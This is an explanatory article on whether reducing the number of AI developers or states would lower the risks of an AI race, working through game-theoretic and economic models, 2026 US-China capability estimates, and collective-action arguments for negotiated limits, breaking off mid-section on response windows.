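# Would Fewer Competitors Lower the Risk of an AI Race?

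## Who is racing, and what fewer competitors could mean

An AI race is a competition in which developers of advanced artificial intelligence each go faster, or spend less on safety, than they would without rivals. A competitor is any company or state able to build AI at or near the most capable level. American politicians and company heads often speak of a race between the United States and China, and the American companies also compete with one another.

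One proposed way to make this competition safer is to have fewer competitors. Governments can affect the number of competitors by allowing or blocking mergers, restricting chip exports, or taking over developers. These steps are hard to reverse, and researchers disagree about whether they would ease the race, make it worse, or leave it unchanged.

People worry most about a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. Some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. States that believe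 this have a reason to hurry even if it is false.

Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable models of their time. They depend on compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Most American frontier developers keep the trained parameters (the "weights") of their best models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model.

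### Why two developers may both hurry

The usual explanation for haste is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose developers A and B each choose between careful and fast work. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

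| | B works carefully | B works fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A works fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because speed gets A to market first. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A therefore chooses speed in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

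In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied a game of this kind to AI companies. They added a probability, p, that A assigns to B being careful. With the numbers above, care is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and speed is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Speed is worth one point more at every value of p, so trusting B is not enough to make A careful unless the payoffs change. Suppose that customers and courts punish a developer that cuts corners to overtake a careful rival, reducing its payoff from 4 to 2. Speed is then worth 2 whatever B does, and A does better with care if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

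That is one of five changes that favour cooperation, according to Askell and colleagues. The others are more trust, larger gains when both sides are careful, smaller losses for a careful developer whose rival hurries, and a worse result when both hurry. They think that pharmaceutical companies, which also want to be first to market, avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation and liability have made safety failures expensive for them. They admit that their model leaves a lot out. It assumes that being first brings an advantage, which is often untrue in business. Real developers can be more or less careful, and they interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier than in a game played once.

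Two competitors are enough to create the trap, so the table gives no reason to expect it to ease when five competitors become two. The distance between competitors also matters. Askell and colleagues expect close frontrunners to find cooperation harder, because a small increase in speed can change who is ahead, while a leader with a long lead loses little by taking its time.

### What there could be fewer of

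People who call for fewer competitors do not always mean the same thing. They may mean fewer companies within one country, which work under the same laws and compete for the same customers and staff. They may instead mean fewer states with a capable AI programme, or fewer actors who could enter the race later. Nobody can observe the number of potential entrants, which grows as chips, published models and know-how spread. If every American developer merged, only one American company would remain in the race, but the Chinese government would still face an American rival.

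How a competitor disappears makes a difference as well:

- In an ordinary merger one company absorbs another, along with its researchers and chips. The number of companies falls and the number of states stays the same.
- Centralisation means merging a country's frontier developers into one project. If the state then funds and directs that project for national ends, it is a government programme, so the kind of competitor changes along with the number.
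- Some developers may give up because of the cost. 80,000 Hours, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and it is not obvious that all six can keep paying for larger models.
- Non-proliferation means keeping further actors from gaining the chips, models or knowledge needed to compete. It mostly limits later entry, although American controls on chip exports to China also hold back a competitor that already exists.
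- In a joint international project, rival states would build advanced AI together. This is the only item on the list that could reduce the number of competing states without any of them dropping out or falling behind.

### What "the risk of a race" can mean

The phrase "risk of an AI race" is also ambiguous. It may mean the risk that a race happens at all. Two companies can sell similar products without racing, in the sense used here, if each would work at the same pace and with the same care on its own. The phrase may also refer to the speed of a race that has already begun, since a faster race leaves less time to find faults and to adapt laws and institutions.

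How much safety the competitors sacrifice is a separate question from how fast they race. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on a level of care and keep competing in research, so a fast race need not be reckless. A developer with little money, meanwhile, might move slowly and still skip its safety tests.

Another danger is war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were the stronger. They could also fear that the balance of power was about to shift. Rendall and colleagues see these dangers as part of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. They also worry that people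 could lose control of AI more intelligent than themselves. That risk has more to do with sacrificing safety than with war, and it would threaten the winner as much as the loser.

The same change can lower one of these risks and raise another. An American project without domestic rivals might take more time to test its models, but the Chinese government might see that project as preparation for dominance and speed up its own work. Whether fewer competitors would lower the risk therefore depends on which competitors and which risk.

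### The competitors in late 2026

American companies lead. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among public models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, according to Tom's Hardware (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). It scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the start-up Moonshot AI, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed models released since 2023 and found that every one at the frontier of its own capabilities index came from the United States. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 has since set a new record of 174 on that index.

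The Chinese competitors are large technology groups, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). Most of them publish the weights of their best models. The lag between frontier and open-weight models is therefore a rough guide to China's position and to how soon a newcomer anywhere could obtain a near-frontier model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of that lag. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, because the lag measured this way grows daily until the next release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka warns that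 companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure other things:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model against public proprietary models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
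| Epoch AI, older data | Chinese against American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| 80,000 Hours, autumn 2026 | Best Chinese against American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The lag is longer in some fields than in others. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, is half a year or slightly more behind in cyber skills. Tom's Hardware reports that the overall Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the American government restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies obstruct distillation, which trains one model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave a gap of about 3 percent in October. That figure measures performance, and a few points on a test can take months to gain,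 so it does not contradict a lag of several months. Most estimates fall between three and seven months, which is close enough for either side to imagine the ranking changing.

This closeness is surprising because the United States has far more compute than China. 80,000 Hours puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Bogaart and colleagues give a narrower ratio, about seven to one, but they count where the world's compute has gone since 2022. On compute alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a lag of 13 to 14 months if China could not draw on the work of American developers through distillation, published ideas, leaked secrets and methods that others have already proved. If that is right, the speed of China's progress depends partly on the speed of America's.

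### How far governments direct the work

All the developers named above are companies. Both governments nonetheless influence what those companies do, by different means.

The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and American officials control which chips may go to China. They also have some say over releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, given concerns about safety and national security (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). These powers fall well short of running a developer. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This is the best-known of several proposals for a single project.

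The Chinese government funds AI companies more directly. The Japanese trade site @IT reports in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* that a state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as part of a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Yet when the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off, to protect the domestic chip industry. A state that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would probably have taken the chips. The decision is consistent with the judgement of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but it is equally consistent with the government expecting a long contest and wanting its own chip supply. The two governments have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, VOA reported.

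So the race in late 2026 is mainly between companies, with two states pushing, funding and restraining them. How much the number of competitors matters may depend on whether companies remain the main competitors.

### The two positions

On one view, fewer competitors would lower the risk. Each developer would have fewer rivals to fear and could take more time. Fewer parties would have to agree to a limit and check that the others kept to it. Even without a treaty, each side might hold back because it fears the result of pressing ahead. Such a standoff would be more stable with two parties than with six, since each would have only one opponent to watch.

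The opposing view is that the number of competitors matters little once the leading one is a government programme. Two rival states are enough for a race, and so is one state that fears a rival, even if the rival is not trying to win. Removing companies or keeping smaller countries out would not reduce that fear.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to when the first is about companies and the second is about states. They disagree about what happens when only two states are left, and about how much a long lead would reassure the leader. In 2026, several heads of American companies called for pacing, which means advancing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked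 people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer. A government that never considers its lead large enough will keep hurrying no matter how many competitors drop out, and the second position assumes that governments in a race behave roughly this way.

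## Why more competitors can make development faster and riskier

The argument for fewer competitors rests partly on mathematical models of races between companies or research teams. Economists and AI researchers have built models that can show the effect of adding competitors, which a two-player prisoner's dilemma cannot. In most of them, an extra competitor makes the race as a whole faster or more dangerous, although the results differ on whether each competitor then tries harder.

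### A contest for one prize

The simplest model does not include danger. Suppose n companies compete for a prize worth V. Each spends an amount x, which it loses whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. If a company's rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x.

Spending one more unit raises the company's expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)². The company keeps spending until this gain has fallen to 1, which is what the unit costs. If the companies are all alike, then Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends V(n − 1)/n². For a prize of 100 this gives:

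| Companies | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each company spends less as rivals join, because its own chance of winning shrinks. Total spending, V(n − 1)/n, still rises, but most of the increase comes from the first few companies. If V is 100, a company without rivals spends nothing on competing, a second company brings the total to 50, a third adds 17, and the tenth adds only 1. If AI companies behave like this, going from three companies to two would reduce total spending much more than going from ten to nine.

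Higher spending does not always make a discovery happen sooner, since ten companies may all do the same work. Economists used models of patent races to study the timing of discoveries.

### Patent races

Glenn Loury (1979) and then Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) described firms that search for the same discovery. A firm makes the discovery at an average rate h, which it can raise by spending more, and its rivals have a combined rate of a. The first to succeed takes the prize V. The discount rate r measures how much less a firm values money that arrives later. Leaving out fixed costs, a firm's expected profit is:

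- Vh/(r + a + h) − x in Loury's model;
- (Vh − x)/(r + a + h) in Lee and Wilde's model.

The formulas differ only in where they place the research cost x. In Loury's model, a firm pays its whole research budget at the start. An extra rival raises a and lowers the firm's chance of winning, but doesn't change what the firm has to pay, so once there are at least two firms, each spends less when another enters. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays x per year until somebody makes the discovery. An extra rival shortens the race, so the firm pays for less time. Waiting also becomes riskier, because a rival may succeed first, so each firm spends more per year.

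In both models, the first discovery comes sooner, on average, when more firms take part. AI developers resemble the firms in both models. A company that has bought its data centres has paid in advance, while one that rents computing power can stop paying when the race ends. The models therefore don't settle whether a sixth developer would make the other five work harder. They also assume that an early discovery is harmless, an assumption that people worried about AI reject.

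### When the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers on AI races build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

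A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while differences in capability can be worth up to ten.

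Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They argue that the first condition roughly described AI researchers, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

The equilibrium without information takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

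1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ. This holds for any number of teams. With more rivals there are more to overtake, but overtaking one of them is less likely to be enough.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.
3. The cut does harm if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n.
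4. The benefit equals the cost when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Where this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

So s = min(1, μ/(ne)), as in the paper, and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. Adding a team doesn't change the benefit of cutting corners, but it reduces the expected loss. Each team's AI is less likely to be the one that gets built, so the team has less reason to worry about its faults. If μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. Three teams choose s = 2/3, for a risk of 33 percent, and five choose s = 2/5, for a risk of 60 percent.

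When a team knows its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and its safety level is c/(en − e + 1) up to a maximum of 1. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety is Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-placed team. With e = 1 the formulas give these risks of disaster, in percent:

| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 33 | 60 |
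| Own capability | 2 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| Everyone's capability | 2 | 42 | 53 | 67 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own capability | 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Everyone's capability | 10 | 10 | 14 | 22 |

Extra teams lower the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams take part. At full enmity, a third team helps once μ exceeds about 5, when the risk with two teams is already down to about 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to keep the separated teams from remembering each other's capabilities.

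The case with public information is probably the closest to AI companies today, since anyone can compare their released models. The average gap between the best and second-best team is μ/(n + 1), so the leader usually has a narrower margin when there are more teams. But the leader responds only to the runner-up, so it would take more care if the runner-up were removed and would not change its behaviour if the fifth-place team were.

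#### Hostility and luck

In the equilibrium without information, the risk depends on n, e and μ only through the ratio ne/μ. Lowering enmity by a third therefore reduces the risk exactly as much as going from three teams to two. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied one way to lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing is then less bad for a company, because some of the winner's money goes to causes the loser also values. Suppose companies pledge half the prize, and regard its going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. For three teams with μ = 2 and no information, this lowers the risk from 33 percent to zero without removing a team.

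Having few competitors does not guarantee safety, either. If μ is 1, two fully hostile teams face a 50 percent risk, and as μ approaches 0, even two teams take no precautions. A race between two hostile competitors can be riskier than one among four that would not much mind losing to each other.

In this model, even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win, and only the winner's AI can cause harm. These assumptions may make the race harsher or milder than a real one. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relaxed both for two competitors in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. When luck helps to decide the winner, cutting corners improves a competitor's chances less, and the race generally becomes safer. Public knowledge of capabilities can then lower the risk too, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. Risk can rise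 when the loser's AI can also cause harm, because losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who take more risks, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

### Companies with limited resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team has no budget to divide, and the only drawback of safety is lost speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that must split scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread across more companies, the industry puts a larger share of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and it is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

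They also found that companies expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while they keep building it.

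Giving each company more resources always speeds up arrival, but its effect on risk changes at the same point. More resources can lower the risk when there are few companies, because a company that can afford both speed and safety will spend some of the money on safety, but they raise it when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A policy that only cut developers' supply of chips could raise the risk in a market that already had few companies.

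One of the three economists, Polborn, had reached a different result the year before. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) models players who choose how much of a dangerous activity to engage in while competing for a prize. The danger requires at least two competitors, but additional players make everyone less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. In both papers rivalry causes the danger, but they differ on the effect of a third or fourth competitor. In Polborn's earlier model, a government that reduced the number of competitors from five to two could increase the danger.

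### Putting numbers on a shared danger

Gan (2026) quantified the effect of each extra developer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint from November 2026. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and code, then checked the output. The model's input values are illustrative.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its compute for capability research, which stays fixed for the whole period. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces both dangers.

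A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer at that level. In the calibration, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the extra time exposed to danger, so delay saves lives. The hazard is shared, so a catastrophe caused by one developer's AI ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π.

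#### What a developer demands before it will wait

Gan's central quantity is the hurdle, the amount of danger one more month of delay must remove before a developer accepts the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

Under a common rule, every developer must keep to the same research share. They all arrive at the same time, so delay doesn't make any of them lose the prize and only postpones their income. The hurdle is then the discount rate, r, which Gan set at 0.25 percent a month.

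A developer that races on its own account reasons differently. If it speeds up, the whole industry faces more danger, but its own AI contributes only one Nth of the total, where N is the number of developers. It gains r for each month saved, plus κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Setting the gain against its part of the danger and multiplying by N gives a hurdle of Nr + κ(N − 1)π. This has three components:

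- The discount rate r is the ordinary cost of waiting, which a common rule also counts.
- A further (N − 1)r appears because each developer weighs only its own part of the danger while keeping the whole benefit of arriving earlier.
- The contest adds κ(N − 1)π. Here κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds. At the fitted value of 0.075 a month, a lead of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain is π, or Π/(Π + NB), and N − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a developer could take the prize.

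For three developers, these are 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 percent a month, or about 8.3 percent in total. A racing developer therefore accepts a delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Adding a developer raises this threshold, because each developer then counts a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to beat.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe risk (%) |
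|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five developers | 10.6 or more | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

Going from five developers to four changes nothing, because in either case developers put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into research. Going from three to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points but leaves it above one half. A single developer would have a hurdle of r, the same as under the common rule, so removing the last rival brings the largest improvement. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so a merger within one country would not be enough to achieve that improvement.

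The risk could fall just as much without reducing the number of developers. If a head start mattered half as much for winning the prize, three developers would face a 49 percent risk, slightly less than two developers face in the baseline. If it did not matter at all, the risk would be 12 percent. In this model, the prize for being first drives the race more than the number of developers does, although the two act together.

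Stricter safety requirements reduce risk less than they seem to, because developers respond by speeding up. If a rule raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the three developers would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, to leave the pace of development unchanged.

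#### What the numbers depend on

These percentages are not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and its 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range. When Gan refitted the model so that three racing developers faced a 25 percent risk, a common rule lowered it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

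Gan also assumed the speed of the three-developer race, setting research at 50 percent of compute and then choosing the κ that makes developers pick that share. A different starting share would also change the figures for two and four developers. No value of κ produces the 50 percent share if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. In a very short takeoff, moving quickly through the dangerous stage can be safer than moving slowly, which weakens the reason to wait.

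This argument depends on delay being useful. If safety knowledge did not build up over time, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. Someone who thinks today's safety research teaches little about future systems therefore has less reason to care how the number of developers affects speed.

The baseline also assumes that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are, even though each brings its own compute and takes none from the others. Three developers are together as dangerous as two working at the same pace, so a newcomer reduces each existing developer's contribution to the danger. Gan did this to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is hard to defend as a description of AI, because a fourth company training its own models would presumably add another place where something could go wrong.

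Gan also tried that version, with a fixed amount of danger per developer. A newcomer then no longer shrinks the part of the danger that each developer counts. It still adds a rival, but it also makes each developer's expected share of the prize smaller compared with the business that developer would keep anyway. The hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer may therefore slow down as others join, much as each company in the Tullock contest spends less.

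The total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five. Each of five developers would work at the same pace as each of two, but the cumulative hazard would be two and a half times as high because there would be five sources of danger instead of two. This version gives the more convincing reason to prefer fewer developers, since it doesn't depend on each developer becoming more reckless as the number of competitors grows.

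#### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every developer immediately publishes its capability findings. Nobody can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each developer's research also advances the frontier they all share, and with it all of the danger, so each takes the full danger into account. The hurdle falls to r and, unusually, the number of developers makes no difference, so two open developers and ten would both choose the pace of the common rule.

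In practice, companies are much less open than this. A company gains a head start when it delays publication or keeps research private. Companies that release open-weight models do not meet the condition either, because they publish a finished product, usually months after the work that produced it. Publication also gives foreign rivals the findings. A government that wanted its companies to share everything would have to find a way to keep the results within the country, or accept that other countries would catch up.

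A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. A smaller cut does no better in proportion. If one developer alone cuts its research to 5 percent of compute, the risk falls to 65 percent, whereas a rule that held all three to 5 percent would lower it to 40 percent.

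Rivals are more likely to respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down when there are fewer developers, according to Gan's formula. They slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each developer keeps, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers, any prize is large enough. The prize must be worth more than 3 times that business with three developers, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. For both results, it matters that rivals believe the restraint will last.

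### What the players are like

The companies in these economic models all pursue profit. Gan's model leaves out harm to anyone outside the industry, and even its common rule maximises the developers' joint profits. A developer that cared about public safety would accept more delay than the formulas predict. A government might accept more delay if it weighed its citizens' deaths more heavily than a company would, or less if it feared a rival's victory more than a company would fear losing any commercial prize. The closest parameter to such fear is enmity (e) in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they consider values only up to e = 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

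Competitors are also more alike in the models than in reality. Gan's developers have the same compute and the same technology, and Armstrong's teams differ in capability but share one level of enmity. Real competitors differ widely in computing power and revenue, which can change how many of them take part. A weak company that expects a strong rival to spend heavily may drop out because it sees no way to recover its costs. If regulators removed that company, they would be removing a competitor that was about to leave anyway.

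Finally, in most of these models, each player chooses only once. The developer in Gan's model cannot start fast and slow down as its AI systems become dangerous, and the teams in Armstrong's never see a rival change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and the related *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other over time, and under some conditions both then hold back.

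## Why a negotiated limit may be easier with fewer parties

In most economic models of AI races, a rule that slows every developer removes much of the danger. Someone has to negotiate and enforce that rule, though, and the best-known theories of cooperation imply that small groups do this better than large ones. The parties to a limit on AI would be governments, since only they can open data centres to foreign inspectors and compel companies to obey, so the difficulty of bargaining depends mainly on the number of states.

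### The case for small groups

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic economic argument that small groups can more easily provide goods that every member enjoys, whether or not that member contributed. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe would be such a good. Suppose the good costs 30 and is worth 100 to the whole group. If the group has two equal members, each gets 50 of the benefit, so either would gain even by paying the full cost alone. If it has five, each gets only 20, so nobody would pay alone. They would need an agreement, and each would prefer that the others pay.

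Olson also expected inequality among members to help, because a member that receives most of the benefit may provide the collective good while smaller members contribute nothing. This applies only partly to AI: a large state could pay for inspections or safety research that help everyone, but it could not slow the whole world by slowing down alone, and its rivals' systems might still cause a disaster.

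Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied similar reasoning to states in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), as did Kenneth Oye in a companion essay, *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). "Anarchy" here means that no authority above the states enforces their promises. Both essays argue that cooperation depends on how far the states' interests overlap, how much they care about their future dealings, and how many states are involved.

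A limit is harder to negotiate with more parties partly because there are more relationships to settle. With n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two parties have one relationship to settle, five have ten and ten have 45. A shared inspectorate reduces the work because it deals with each of the ten governments once. But the treaty still has to satisfy every pair of governments that distrust each other, and a clause that reassures one pair may alarm another.

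Cheating is also easier to trace with two parties. If a model appears whose training must have exceeded the agreed limit, a state that kept its word knows the other party is responsible. With ten parties, it would have nine suspects. This advantage is weaker for AI, because the model could also have come from a company acting without its government's knowledge or from a country that never signed.

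Punishing a violation is also simpler with two parties. If one breaks the limit, the other can resume development, and the cheat loses what it had gained from the agreement. If one of five breaks it, a state that resumes development in response also endangers the three others that complied, and they may then resume as well. A narrower penalty, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips, would spare them, but imposing it is a burden that each state would rather leave to the others. Axelrod and Keohane called this the sanctioning problem. Larger groups that do manage to act together have an advantage, though, since an embargo by five suppliers hurts more than an embargo by one.

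Finally, each additional party is another government that may refuse to sign. If each government independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting the terms, the chance that all would accept would be 81 percent with two governments, 59 percent with five, and 35 percent with ten. Real governments influence one another, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. A government whose signature everyone needs can also demand concessions in return. Oye added that a larger group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future or cannot control what happens within its own borders.

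Leaving a difficult state out of the talks solves this problem only if that state cannot build dangerous AI. If it can, the agreement becomes easier to sign but covers less of the danger.

### How patient the parties must be

Economists illustrate how the number of parties affects an agreement with sellers who agree to keep prices high. Suppose n equal sellers together earn 100 a month, so each earns 100/n. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market and earns almost 100. The others find out after a month and cut their prices too, and from then on nobody makes a profit.

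Let δ be today's value of one unit of profit next month. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the sellers may not be dealing with one another next month. Keeping the agreement forever is worth (100/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 100/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth 100, so keeping the agreement is at least as good if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If the others need k months to notice, the cheat has the whole market for that long, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The last column below shows the longest discovery can take under this condition when δ is 0.95 a month.

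| Sellers | Pairs | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement | Longest delay before discovery, in whole months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 2 |

Going from ten sellers to five lowers the required δ by only 0.1, while going from five to two lowers it by 0.3. An agreement between two sellers can also survive much slower detection than one among ten. These numbers are the most favourable because they assume the harshest punishment, a permanent price war. Milder punishments would require more patience from groups of every size.

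An important difference with AI is that the threat of later retaliation may not deter cheating. A seller that cheats still has to face its competitors next month, but a state that secretly builds superintelligence and gains a decisive advantage may never have to face its rivals as equals again. Later retaliation would then be no deterrent, however few parties there are, so the other side has to discover the secret project and respond before it succeeds.

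### How long two countries have to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long one country might take to catch up with another that stops advancing. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which at first supplies 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

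Suppose both countries pause capability research and the follower secretly resumes. The leader must discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time available for discovery the response window, which is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

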